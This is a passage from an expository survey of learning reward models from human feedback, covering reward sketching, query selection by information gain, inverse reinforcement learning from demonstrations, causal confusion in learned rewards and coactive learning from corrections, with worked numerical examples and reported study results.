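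A ranking carries more information than a single comparison. Ordering four clips from best to worst settles six pairwise comparisons at once, but they aren't independent, because if A beats B and B beats C, then A must also beat C. Four clips can be ordered in 24 ways, so ranking them gives at most log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits.

In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) used reward sketching, in which people drew a curve under a video of a robot arm to show how close the arm was to completing its task at each moment. Labellers scrubbed back and forth through the video while drawing, and a green band at the top of the graph marked success. One person could label hundreds of frames a minute.

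People agreed on which moments of an episode were better but not on the scale of their sketches, so the researchers converted each sketch back into comparisons. Whenever two frames from one episode differed by more than 0.2 on the sketch, the loss penalised the reward model unless it scored the better frame at least 0.1 higher. A second penalty pushed the scores of successful frames above 0.9 and those of other frames below 0.7.

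A reward model for a block-stacking task learned from 1,201 sketched episodes, less than seven hours of video, and then scored 193 hours of recorded robot experience. A policy trained only on those recordings stacked ordinary blocks in 60% of trials on the real robot, and another policy lifted them in 80%. These results did not come from watching and judging alone, because the recordings included demonstrations by people controlling the arm.

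The table gives the most information that one answer of each kind can provide. The figure for the sketch is based on a 20-second episode and a curve that can move between five distinguishable levels once a second.

| Judgement | Upper limit (bits) |
|---|---|
| Critique of one clip | 1 |
| Comparison of two clips | 1 |
| Comparison with "equally good" as a third answer | 1.6 |
| Ranking of four clips | 4.6 |
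| Sketch of one episode | 46 |

Real sketches convey less information, since progress usually rises smoothly and neighbouring moments are largely redundant. They can also be slow to draw. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), one contractor took eight hours to draw 500 sketches containing about 20,000 reward values, or roughly 42 values a minute. Cabi and colleagues expect sketching to work badly for cyclic movements such as walking, where no moment is closer to the goal than the last, and for tasks in which speed matters. Still, the amount of information that passive labellers can convey varies too widely to be judged from the word "passive" alone.

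### Choosing which clips to show

The learner can easily choose which clips a watching labeller compares, because it already has a store of clips and can score every possible pair before showing any. Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many pairs as they needed. They trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on a different sample of the labellers' answers, and kept the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most.

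*Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) measures disagreement by counting votes. If a fraction p of the ensemble predicts that the labeller will prefer the first clip, the disagreement is p(1 − p), which is highest when the vote splits evenly. Information gain also depends on how confident each prediction is. Each of the following two pairs of clips splits an ensemble of four evenly.

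| Predicted probability that the labeller prefers the first clip | Disagreement by votes | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.71 bits |
| 0.52, 0.52, 0.48, 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.001 bits |

For the first pair, each model predicts a clear preference, and the labeller's answer will be evidence against half of them. For the second, all four models predict that the labeller will find the clips nearly equal, so the two answers are almost equally likely. Taking the variance of the probabilities instead of the votes would also distinguish these pairs, but variance is not measured in bits.

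In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) found the same weakness in volume removal, a popular method that picks the question expected to eliminate the most probability from the candidate rewards. A robot learning how fast to move, with all speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely, would ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. A correct answer would halve the possibilities, but people can't tell the two speeds apart.

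Volume removal gives its highest possible score to a pair of identical clips. The labeller picks either clip with probability 0.5 whatever the reward, so every candidate reward loses half its probability. This counts as progress under the formula, although the candidates' relative probabilities haven't changed. The method had worked in practice only because its search tended to stop at better questions. Information gain avoids the problem by subtracting the labeller's uncertainty about the answer from the robot's. The two are equal when the clips are identical, so the pair scores zero.

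Fifteen people answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and twelve answered questions about a physical Fetch robot reaching around obstacles. Each answered 15 questions chosen by each method, in random order. They rated the information-gain questions easier in all three settings (p < 0.005). In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour that resulted from their answers to those questions (p < 0.05).

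Measuring questions in bits also gives a rule for when to stop asking them. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain, such as one for the time it takes to answer, and prove that the robot should stop when the penalty exceeds the gain for every remaining question. Someone still has to decide how many bits a minute of the labeller's time is worth. The method also depends on an accurate model of which questions people find hard.

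### When random selection does as well

Choosing comparisons carefully doesn't always help. In some tasks in the 2017 experiments, choosing by disagreement did worse than choosing at random. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated running robot on 300 comparisons from each of two simulated labellers with different priorities. Picking the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times larger gave only a modest gain over random picks. The length of the clips mattered more, with clips of 50 time steps eventually beating those of 35 or 1. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) concludes that random selection is also hard to outperform for language models.

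The result about clip length doesn't account for labelling time, because a simulated labeller judges 50 steps as quickly as one. Longer clips are better when the number of questions is fixed, but they may not be when human time is fixed, because people in the 2017 experiments took longer to judge longer clips and the model learned less from each frame.

Other evidence favours selecting what labellers judge over sampling it at random. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built *B-Pref*, a benchmark with simulated labellers, and compared several ways of choosing pairs. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) adopted disagreement-based selection because it had reliably produced the best policies in that comparison. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) proves that on some problems, a learner that samples situations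 at random is likely to end up with a clearly inferior policy.

Random sampling can fail when important situations are rare. If one situation in 1,000 reveals an important preference, a learner that asks about 500 randomly chosen situations has a 61% chance of missing it. Random selection misses little when most clips are informative, as is probably true of a robot that only has to run. It also needs no extra computation, and a bad estimate of uncertainty can't skew it.

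### Letting the labeller choose the moment

The labeller can also decide when to comment. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) compared feedback requested by the system with feedback volunteered by the user. Participants sorted crates in a virtual-reality workshop while a humanoid robot carried crates to and from their station and crossed the paths of two other robots. They used a pop-up to give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on whether the robot had kept sufficient distance from others. The pop-up appeared for one group after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt, while participants in the other group opened it whenever they liked.

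Forty-eight people completed sessions of up to 15 minutes. The researchers excluded four who gave no feedback, which left 21 in the system-initiated group and 23 in the user-initiated group. After the sessions, participants filled in questionnaires on their sense of safety, sense of control and mental workload.

| Measure | Requested by the system | Volunteered by the user |
|---|---|---|
| Mean responses per person | 9.22 | 5.24 |
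| Mean share of positive responses | 93% | 78% |

The groups showed no credible difference in workload or in time spent on each response, but volunteered feedback matched people's sense of safety much better than requested feedback. A one-unit rise in the standardised safety score multiplied the odds of a thumbs-up by about 2.9 in the user-initiated group and 1.1 in the system-initiated group, a difference of 1.0 on the log-odds scale (95% credible interval 0.13 to 1.9). There was weaker evidence that volunteered feedback also tracked how close the robot had come to colliding with the participant (0.16, interval −0.01 to 0.35).

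The limit on how much information each answer can carry helps explain how fewer answers can be worth more. An answer that is positive 93% of the time carries at most 0.37 bits, and one that is positive 78% of the time carries at most 0.76. On those averages, nine requested answers could convey about 3.4 bits and five volunteered ones about 4.0, before counting what the learner might infer from their timing.

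The experiment doesn't show that volunteered feedback trains better robots, because the robot followed a fixed navigation program throughout and nobody trained a reward model on the answers. Participants completed the safety questionnaire at the end, so it can show that people who felt unsafe gave more negative answers, but not that they gave them at the right moments. Coroiu and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts coincided with a completed delivery, which may have encouraged approval. The wording may also have encouraged it, since the robot always stopped before a collision and its distance was in that sense "sufficient". The study also compares volunteered feedback only with questions asked on a fixed schedule, and a learner that chose its questions by information gain might have done better.

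Excluding the four silent participants also hides a risk of waiting for volunteers, which is that some people never comment.

### Behaviour the labeller never sees

A labeller can't approve of something the agent hasn't done. Early in training, an agent acts mostly at random, and Lee and colleagues note that its clips are too alike and too incoherent for labellers' answers to convey much. This affects critiques most. If 95% of clips are bad, a critique carries at most 0.29 bits on average, whereas a labeller comparing two failures can still pick the less bad one.

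One remedy is to let the agent explore before anyone judges it, so that the first clips show a variety of behaviour. PEBBLE, a method that Lee and colleagues tested, first rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. Adikari and colleagues do the same, calculating this temporary reward from the distance between the agent's current state and the most similar states it has already visited. Exploration alone won't produce a skilled manoeuvre that takes many coordinated steps, which is one reason some systems start from demonstrations.

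Labellers can also decline to choose between two clips. On a simulated four-legged robot, a simulated labeller that skipped pairs of poor clips and another that marked nearly equal clips as ties each led to better policies than one that always chose the better clip. Learning a correct preference between two similar failures can apparently interfere with learning larger differences.

The learner can also construct clips that the agent hasn't produced. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* used a learned simulation of the environment to synthesise 200 trajectories that the first reward model scored as especially good or bad. A contractor sketched rewards for these in two hours, so the researchers could correct the model where its scores were most extreme.

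### Crediting the wrong feature

A reward model trained on many consistent answers can still misrepresent what people liked. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 simulated comparisons per task, then compared policies trained on the learned reward with policies trained on the true one.

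| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person with a spoon | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, let d be the spoon's position relative to the mouth, positive in front of the face and negative behind it. The true reward falls as the distance |d| grows, but in nearly all the training trajectories the spoon approached from the front, where d and |d| are equal. The reward model therefore learned to prefer a low d. It scored a spoon five centimetres behind the mouth higher than one at the lips, so the policy moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

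*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) compares such errors with those of agents in the game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and agents learned to run right instead of to get the coin.

A comparison shows which trajectory the labeller preferred but not why, which is part of the difficulty. Still, a lack of labels was not the main problem. The 52,326 comparisons covered every possible pair of just 324 trajectories, so together they carried at most about 2,240 bits, the information in a complete ranking of 324 items. Increasing the comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised success at feeding from 6% to 60%, but success at reaching rose only from 4% to 10%, and scratching hardly improved. More comparisons of trajectories with the spoon in front of the face can't show whether the reward should depend on d or |d|.

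Several remedies had only limited success. In the reaching task, removing inputs that were irrelevant to the true reward, such as the arm's angular velocity, greatly improved the policy. This didn't help in the feeding task, because the misleading input there was the spoon's position, which the model needed. A penalty for straying from the training data made the results worse, because the policy learned to exploit the penalty too.

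The most natural remedy is to keep collecting labels on the agent's current behaviour, so that the labeller sees the spoon go behind the head and objects. When Christiano and colleagues collected labels only at the start of training, their agent in the game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced endless rallies. Collecting labels throughout training prevented this. Cabi and colleagues looked for episodes in which the reward model gave high scores to bad behaviour, sketched new reward curves for some of them and retrained the model. Two or three rounds were usually enough. In a separate experiment, a robot learned to insert a USB plug with over 80% success within eight hours, starting from 100 sketched demonstrations, with about 65 more sketches added during training.

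Tien and colleagues had less success. In each of 50 rounds, they added comparisons involving ten new trajectories from the latest policy, but the policies remained poor. They sampled the new trajectories automatically, whereas Cabi and colleagues' labellers looked for the errors and marked where in the episode each one occurred. This difference may explain the contrasting results, although the tasks and training methods also differed and no experiment has isolated its effect.

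New labels also can't supply an input that the reward model lacks. When Tien and colleagues withheld information about the food from the reward model, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded 4% of the time. In the scratching task, the model had all the raw measurements it needed but failed to combine them. Performance improved sharply only when they added an input that recorded whether a scratch had occurred.

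## What is gained and lost when people produce the behaviour themselves?

A labeller who only watches depends on the agent to produce something worth judging, but one who guides a robot arm around a laptop gives the learner a good path even if the agent would never have found it. The learner then has to work out which reward would lead a person to take that path, a problem called inverse reinforcement learning.

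### From a demonstration to a reward

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method that many later ones extend. It gives each trajectory τ the probability

$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\tau'} e^{R(\tau')}$$

R(τ) is the trajectory's total reward. Z, the partition function, is the sum of the same exponential over every trajectory the person could have produced. This is the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 and all possible trajectories in the choice set. The method is named for this distribution, which has the highest entropy of all those that reproduce the demonstrator's average behaviour.

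Fitting means finding the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each step compares a feature's average in the demonstrations with its predicted average under the current reward, then changes the feature's weight in proportion to the difference. Suppose the only feature is whether a path stays clear of the laptop. Half of the possible paths do, and so do nine out of ten demonstrations. With a weight of 0, the model predicts that 50% of paths will stay clear, so the weight rises. It stops at ln 9, or about 2.2, where the model predicts 90%.

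### The sum over all the alternatives

An arm that chooses among five moves at each of 20 steps can follow about 95 trillion paths. Demonstrations are appealing because an arm moving at random has about a one in 95 trillion chance of producing any particular path.

In a small world with a complete map, the learner can work backwards from the goal instead of listing every path. For each location, it calculates one total covering every way of finishing from there, so paths with the same ending share most of the calculation. Ziebart and colleagues used a map of Pittsburgh with over 300,000 road segments and GPS records from 25 taxi drivers, and sped up the fitting by considering only reasonably good routes. On trips kept out of training, the route their model rated most likely matched 79% of the driver's actual route by distance, compared with 72% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest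 route.

A robot arm moves continuously, and its program may not be able to predict how objects will respond. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, therefore estimated Z from M sampled trajectories:

$$Z \approx \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{e^{R(\tau_j)}}{q(\tau_j)}$$

Here q(τ) is the probability of sampling trajectory τ. Dividing by it keeps frequently sampled trajectories from counting too much.

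The estimate of Z can be badly wrong if the sample misses the trajectories with the highest reward. If one of 1,000 possible trajectories has a reward of 10 and the rest have 0, Z is about 23,000, but 50 random samples will miss that one 95% of the time and give an estimate of 1,000. The estimate then gives no sign that the learned reward favours a trajectory nobody demonstrated.

Finn and colleagues addressed this problem by training a policy on the current reward and using its trajectories as the sample. If the reward gives some strange motion too high a score, the policy tends to produce that motion, and the next fitting step lowers the motion's score. They used this method to teach a PR2 robot to place a dish gently in a rack. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes the partition function as the main computational challenge for maximum-entropy methods.

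Imitation learning avoids Z. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each situation, without learning a reward. This is easier, but if someone moves the laptop, a policy that has only copied movements may carry the cup over it. Errors also compound, because each one takes the robot further from the situations in the demonstrations. A learned reward can guide the robot in new situations if the reward is correct.

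### What one demonstration leaves open

Suppose the arm can go straight over the laptop or curve around it, with the cup upright or tilted. The robot starts by assigning equal probability to five possible rewards, each of which gives two points for each of two features. The owner then demonstrates the curved path with the cup upright.

| What the owner wants | Probability of the demonstrated path | Robot's belief afterwards |
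|---|---|---|
| Clear of the laptop, cup upright | 0.78 | 44% |
| Curved path, cup upright | 0.78 | 44% |
| Straight path, cup upright | 0.10 | 6% |
| Clear of the laptop, cup tilted | 0.10 | 6% |
| Straight path, cup tilted | 0.01 | 1% |

One demonstration makes three of the five rewards unlikely. Comparing the curved and straight paths, both with the cup upright, would have given no evidence about tilt.

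The first two rewards remain tied because every path that avoids the laptop is also curved. Repeating the demonstration won't separate them, but moving the laptop can. If that clears the straight path and the owner carries the cup upright along it, that choice is about four times as probable under the first reward as under the second.

Ziebart and colleagues mention an extreme case of this ambiguity, in which the reward is zero everywhere. All behaviour is then equally good, so any demonstration counts as optimal. Under their probabilities, a zero reward explains the owner's path poorly, because it gives that path only a one in four chance.

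People can also help by giving instructions. The survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) describes Masked IRL, a method in which a language model uses a person's instructions to identify which parts of the scene matter to the task.

### Teaching one feature at a time

The robot in this example could already measure its distance from the laptop. When a robot lacks a feature like this, the labeller can teach the feature with feature traces. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) had people start where a feature was strongest, such as directly above the laptop, and move the arm steadily away until the distance seemed safe. The method assumes that the feature's value falls along the trace, so the person doesn't have to give numbers.

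A neural network then learns to assign a feature value to each state s, using the Bradley–Terry formula with feature values in place of rewards. Its loss is

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{\text{ordered}} \log P(s \succ s') - \lambda \sum_{\text{equal}} \big[\log P(s \succ s') + \log P(s' \succ s)\big]$$

The first sum covers every pair of states on the same trace, with the earlier state as s. A trace of 31 states, the average length in one experiment, gives 465 such pairs. The second sum pairs the starts of different traces with each other, and the ends with each other. It pushes the paired states towards equal values, as a tie between two clips does. λ sets the weight of this second sum.

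Some features have no simple path from high to low values. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), an earlier paper on the method, describes how to teach a robot to avoid passing between two objects. One option is to start on the line between the objects, move away at a right angle and label how strongly the feature applies at the start.

On a seven-jointed arm, four traces from an expert were enough to teach height above the table or closeness to the laptop, but the gap between two objects needed more traces. Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught three features each by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. Their features were far more accurate than an untrained network's and not significantly worse than the experts' (p = 0.10), although a study this small could easily miss a difference. Several participants knew which traces to give but found the mouse frustrating.

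Rewards built from experts' features mostly generalised better than rewards a network learned directly from demonstrations, but the advantage was less clear with novices' features. The robot can also detect when it lacks a feature. If a person's push seems an inefficient way to change any feature the robot already measures, it prompts the person for traces.

### Errors from the demonstrator and the interface

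A person must be able to do the task reasonably well to give a useful demonstration. Maximum-entropy methods treat mistakes as noise. In the one-feature example, if only six out of ten demonstrations stay clear of the laptop, the weight falls from 2.2 to 0.4, so the robot still prefers to avoid the laptop, but only weakly.

Treating mistakes as noise helps less when many demonstrations share the same error, and control systems can cause such errors. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team added a 200-millisecond delay to a simulated arm. Operators then took about 26 seconds instead of 13 to reach a two-centimetre target, because the delay made them overshoot, wait and correct.

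The team also tested whether such movements persist after training. It trained four policies to move blocks, each by imitating a different set of 100 demonstrations. The share of demonstrations with pauses and detours was 0%, 20%, 50% or 80%, depending on the set. From the 0% set to the 80% set, the average wrist path grew by 0.215 metres in the demonstrations and by 0.194 metres in the policies' movements, so the policies reproduced about 90% of the extra distance. They reproduced only 45% of the extra jerkiness. The policy trained on the 80% set also took 29% longer to finish.

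These policies imitated actions and had no learned reward. But a reward learner could also make a mistake by treating the detours as evidence that people don't mind long paths.

Better controls prevent some of the errors. On a mobile robot, operators who controlled every part through hand controllers took a median of 36 seconds to pick an item off the floor and place it on a table. They took 17 seconds when they controlled the robot's base and head with a headset and software moved its waist.

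Coaching may also help. In *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026), Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues built a system that checks each demonstration for stalls, jerky motion and other faults, then gives the operator feedback on what to change. In a pilot with three novices, the one who received this feedback improved faster than the other two, but one person's improvement is very weak evidence.

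Researchers can also filter out poor demonstrations. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of them can harm an already trained policy. It ranks demonstrations by their power spectral density, which measures how much of a motion is slow and how much is rapid oscillation. This ranking would probably detect trembling more easily than a smooth detour, although the Maniformer team's policies copied detours most faithfully.

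Other methods estimate how skilled or noisy each demonstrator is. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) points out that these estimates don't show whether poor demonstrations alone are enough to infer the true reward.

Demonstrators may also rely on information that the robot doesn't have. In a Maniformer experiment, operators had to make the robot pick up a block outside its view with the nearer arm. When operators could see the block directly, the trained policy chose the correct arm 50% of the time, no better than chance. Giving operators the robot's view barely helped (53%) if they already knew where the block was. When operators first made the robot lean over and look, the policy chose correctly in all 30 trials. More demonstrations without this search would not have supplied the missing information.

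### Showing what to avoid

People usually demonstrate success, which leaves the learner with little evidence about failure. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) tested Robometer, a general reward model for robots. Robometer scored a failed pouring attempt at 0.77, while a person had scored it at 0.4. In a cup-stacking task, it gave about half the full score before any cup had moved. Training a robot on these scores reduced its success at stacking from 45% to 5%.

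A labeller can demonstrate failures on purpose. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues retrained the reward model Robometer with failures from four sources: an operator guiding the arm through mistakes, the robot's own attempts, videos of a person failing by hand, and a simulation. Across three tasks, robots trained with the original model succeeded 40% of the time on average, while those trained with the retrained versions averaged 60% to 73%. The operator-guided failures produced the highest average, but each average came from only 60 trials, too few to rank the sources reliably.

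The videos needed no robot, which makes failures easy to produce. But people also had to score the attempts from every source except the simulation, so most of these reward models learned from passive judgements as well as from behaviour that people produced.

A failed demonstration can also distinguish between rewards that otherwise fit the data equally well. If the owner demonstrates a curved path that still crosses the laptop and marks the path as bad, the robot learns that the curve was not what mattered.

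### Going beyond the demonstrator

A learner that treats every demonstration as good behaviour may do no better than the demonstrator. If poor demonstrations are ranked, the learner can infer how to improve on them. T-REX, a method from 2019, uses rankings in this way. Suppose three paths pass the laptop at 5, 10 and 15 centimetres, and the owner ranks the widest first. A reward that rises with distance fits this ranking and would score a path at 20 centimetres higher still. That score may be wrong, since the owner may want 15 centimetres and no more.

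Some methods don't need a person to rank the demonstrations. Self-Supervised Reward Regression adds different amounts of noise to demonstrations and assumes the noisier versions are worse. But it failed to learn a successful policy in Li and colleagues' tests, where the demonstrators were competent but the controls restricted all of them in the same way.

Li and colleagues' progress-based reward avoided this problem. In a test with a joystick that could move only one axis of a robot arm at a time, a policy that copied the demonstrations took 100 seconds to complete a pick-and-place task, while a policy trained on the progress reward took 12 seconds.

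This works if the controls caused the slow movements. If the person deliberately took a longer route to keep coffee away from a laptop, a progress reward could favour the shortcut. The method also requires a clear goal state, so it doesn't suit tasks such as walking or keeping a room tidy.

### Doing a task and teaching it

Kaufmann and colleagues note that even skilled people may not demonstrate what they want from a machine. For example, someone who drives fast may want a self-driving car to be cautious. People may also change how they act when they know a robot is learning from them.

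*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) distinguishes literal demonstrators, who only try to do the task well, from pedagogic ones, who try to teach. In the paper's example, a robot that may walk on pavement has to learn whether it may also walk on grass. If grass is allowed and the pavement and grass routes are equally good, a literal demonstrator picks one at random, while a pedagogic demonstrator always walks on the grass to show that it's allowed.

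Suppose the robot initially considers it equally likely that grass is forbidden or allowed, and then sees the person take the pavement. The probability that grass is forbidden rises to two thirds if the robot assumes a literal demonstrator, and to one if it assumes a teacher. The robot that assumes a teacher will be wrong if the person was in fact literal and happened to choose the pavement when grass was allowed. If the robot instead mistakes a teacher for a literal demonstrator, its belief still moves in the right direction, but less than it could have.

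Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds in any task where the person and the robot share the same payoff. If U is that payoff, with the person's behaviour first and the robot's assumption second, then

$$U(\text{teach}, \text{teach}) \ge U(\text{teach}, \text{literal}) \ge U(\text{literal}, \text{literal}) \ge U(\text{literal}, \text{teach})$$

The first and last inequalities hold because the robot responds best when its assumption is correct. The middle one holds because teachers adapt their demonstrations to a robot that assumes literal behaviour, so they do at least as well with it as literal demonstrators.

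They then tested the two assumptions on demonstrations from 60 people in an earlier study. Participants crossed a grid with tiles of three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost them points. One group earned points only for their own moves. The other group also earned points for how well another person did after seeing their demonstration, and often visited several safe colours or looped over them.

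As the proof predicted, a robot that wrongly assumed teaching was less accurate than one that wrongly assumed literal behaviour. But assuming teaching did not help even when people were trying to teach. The robot that assumed literal behaviour did slightly better with these people, though not significantly.

Part of the explanation is that the teaching model was the better description of only 70% of the people asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mix of people, the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching fell to 90%, which was still too high to explain the result with real people. Giving the robot a model that predicted people's actions better didn't help, because a model can get better at predicting actions while getting worse at inferring the reward behind them.

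Milli and Dragan conclude that it may be safer for a robot to assume that people are behaving literally. Designers can still ask people to teach, because the most accurate combination in the experiment was a robot that made this assumption and a person who was trying to be informative.

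## How does a reward model learn from corrections to finished behaviour?

Correcting an agent's proposal is easier than giving a demonstration, because the labeller only has to improve the behaviour, not produce good behaviour from start to finish. A labeller who couldn't guide a robot arm around a laptop may still be able to move one badly placed point on its path. But a correction is weaker evidence than a demonstration, because the corrected path may still be far from the best one, and the learner has to work out which of the changes the person wanted.

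### Learning from slight improvements

Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) generalised this exchange in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*. In each round of coactive learning, the agent proposes the option its reward model scores highest, the person returns a somewhat better one, and the agent updates the model. For example, an online service recommends one film, but the customer browses and rents another. The second film is probably better for that customer, though they may have missed an even better one.

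The reward is a weighted sum of features. If w is the list of weights, A the proposal, A′ the correction and φ the features of each, the update is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \varphi(A') - \varphi(A)$$

Suppose the features of a robot arm's path are its clearance from the laptop and its speed, and both weights start at 0. The arm proposes a close, fast path with features (0.2, 0.9), and the owner changes it to one with features (0.8, 0.7). The difference, (0.6, −0.2), becomes the new weights. These reward clearance but penalise speed, although the owner may have given up some speed only to get round the laptop.

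Later rounds can repair this mistake. With its new weights, the robot might propose a wide, slow path with features (1.0, 0.3). If the owner changes it to (0.9, 0.6), the update adds (−0.1, 0.3) to the weights. They become (0.5, 0.1), so speed raises a path's score again.

Shivaswamy and Joachims used an earlier study of web search to check whether ordinary behaviour supplies real improvements. Sixteen students had each answered ten questions using Google. For each question, the researchers took the first list of results and moved everything the student had clicked to the top. By five assessors' rankings, the new list was better than the original for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. Most of the remaining lists were unchanged. Some students had unknowingly received results in reverse order or with the top two swapped, but their clicks still produced accurate improvements.

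### How weak a correction can be

The theory measures a correction by α, the share of the possible improvement that the person supplies. If the proposal scores 2, the correction 4 and the best option 10, the person has supplied 2 of a possible 8 points, so α is 0.25. In general, with A* as the best option,

$$R(A') - R(A) \ge \alpha\,[R(A^*) - R(A)] - \xi$$

The slack, ξ, allows for corrections that fall short of the improvement α requires. In this example, where α is 0.25, a correction that scored only 3 would need a slack of 1, and one that lowered the score to 1 would need a slack of 3. The learner doesn't have to know α or ξ.

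Regret in this setting is the gap in true reward between the best option and the agent's proposal, averaged over T rounds. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that

$$\text{average regret} \le \frac{2B\,\lVert w^* \rVert}{\alpha\sqrt{T}} + \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \xi_t$$

Here w* is the vector of true weights, ‖w*‖ is its length, and B is an upper limit on the length of any option's feature vector.

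The proof uses the learned weights to bound the total improvement the person supplies. Each update adds the difference between a correction and a proposal, so the dot product of the learned weights and the true weights equals the total improvement so far. The agent always proposes the option that the learned weights rank highest, so an update never has a positive component along those weights, and after T rounds their length is at most 2B√T. The total improvement therefore can't exceed 2B√T × ‖w*‖, and the average improvement per round must shrink as T grows. If the person always supplies at least a share α of the possible improvement, small improvements mean that the proposals were already close to the best option.

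Halving α doubles the first term of the bound. Since that term shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, returning it to its old value takes four times as many rounds. With B and ‖w*‖ both equal to 1, the term reaches 0.1 after 1,600 rounds if α is 0.5 and after 6,400 if α is 0.25. These worst-case figures hold for any sequence of tasks, but people have trained robots with far fewer corrections.

Even perfect corrections wouldn't improve the 1/√T rate in the worst case. Shivaswamy and Joachims show this with a series of situations that each depend on a different weight, so what the learner finds out in one doesn't help with the next. Weak corrections raise the number of rounds needed by a constant factor but don't change the rate.

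Random and systematic errors affect the second term differently. A version of the bound requires corrections to be good enough only on average, so occasional bad ones do little harm if better ones make up for them. Consistent bias is worse, since an average slack of 0.1 with α at 0.25 adds 0.4 to the bound, however many rounds there are.

### Coactive learning on two robots

Jain and colleagues adapted the algorithm for the PR2 and Baxter robots and evaluated it on 35 household tasks and 16 grocery checkout tasks, including pouring water, moving an egg carton and carrying a knife near a person. The reward model's features recorded whether objects were heavy, fragile, sharp, hot, liquid or electronic, so the model could learn to keep liquids away from electronics in general. Another 75 features described the arm's posture, the carried object's tilt and oscillation, and its distance from nearby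 surfaces.

For each task, the robot generated a varied set of paths and ranked them, and the user watched the top ones in a simulator before the arm moved. The user could either tap a better path to re-rank them or move a waypoint by hand. Either way, the learner received a proposed path and an improved one, and applied the same update.

Re-ranking doesn't help when all the top paths are bad but already in the right order. A labeller can then move a waypoint to create a path that the robot hadn't generated. Jain and colleagues also recommend moving waypoints to get an untrained robot started and to fix a small error in an otherwise good path.

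To measure performance, experts rated 2,100 household paths and 1,300 checkout paths from 1 to 5. Each score below is the rating of the robot's top-ranked path divided by the best rating available, averaged over 20 rounds of feedback. All the learners started untrained.

| Method | Baxter, checkout | PR2, household |
|---|---|---|
| Planning that ignores preferences | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Preferences written by hand | 0.57 | 0.44 |
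| Learning that treats each correction as the best path | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Coactive learning | 0.89 | 0.85 |

Hand-written rules could keep a glass of water upright, but the researchers found it hard to write rules for other requirements, such as not moving heavy objects over fragile ones. Coactive learning also carried over to new tasks. A robot trained on similar tasks started with a better ranking than an untrained one, although the two eventually performed equally well. A system trained directly on the experts' ratings started ahead on new tasks, but coactive learning overtook it after about five rounds of feedback. Only the coactive learner received feedback on the new tasks, so the later rounds of the comparison favour it.

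With re-ranking, the robot learned faster when users had better options to choose from. Picking the first path better than the top one, or the best of the top five, taught it faster than picking the best of five random paths.

### Did users prefer re-ranking?

In the user study, five people trained Baxter and two trained PR2. They worked through ten tasks of increasing difficulty, using either kind of feedback until they were satisfied with the top-ranked path. On average, they gave three re-rankings and two manual corrections per task. Training Baxter took 5.5 minutes per task, with individual averages between 4.6 and 7.8 minutes. Baxter's users' average ratings of their own final paths were between 3.0 and 4.4 on a scale of 1 to 5.

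Jain and colleagues conjecture from these counts that re-ranking is easier than moving an arm with many joints. Kaufmann and colleagues go further and describe the study as concluding that people usually prefer re-ranking when the agent has a large range of possible actions, and improving the path themselves when the task is complex.

The study doesn't support the first half of that statement. It reports how often users gave each kind of feedback, which doesn't directly measure preference, and users may have re-ranked more often because each re-ranking achieved less. Both robots had seven-jointed arms, so there was no smaller range of actions for comparison. The training times combine both kinds of feedback, so they don't show which was quicker.

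Jain and colleagues found that users made more manual corrections on harder tasks, which the researchers attribute to the precision of moving a waypoint directly. The interface also mattered, since users found it harder to correct waypoints in PR2's simulator than to move Baxter's arm by hand. The study had only seven users, so it is best read as showing that people can train these robots in minutes and will use both kinds of feedback when they have the choice.

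### Three readings of one correction

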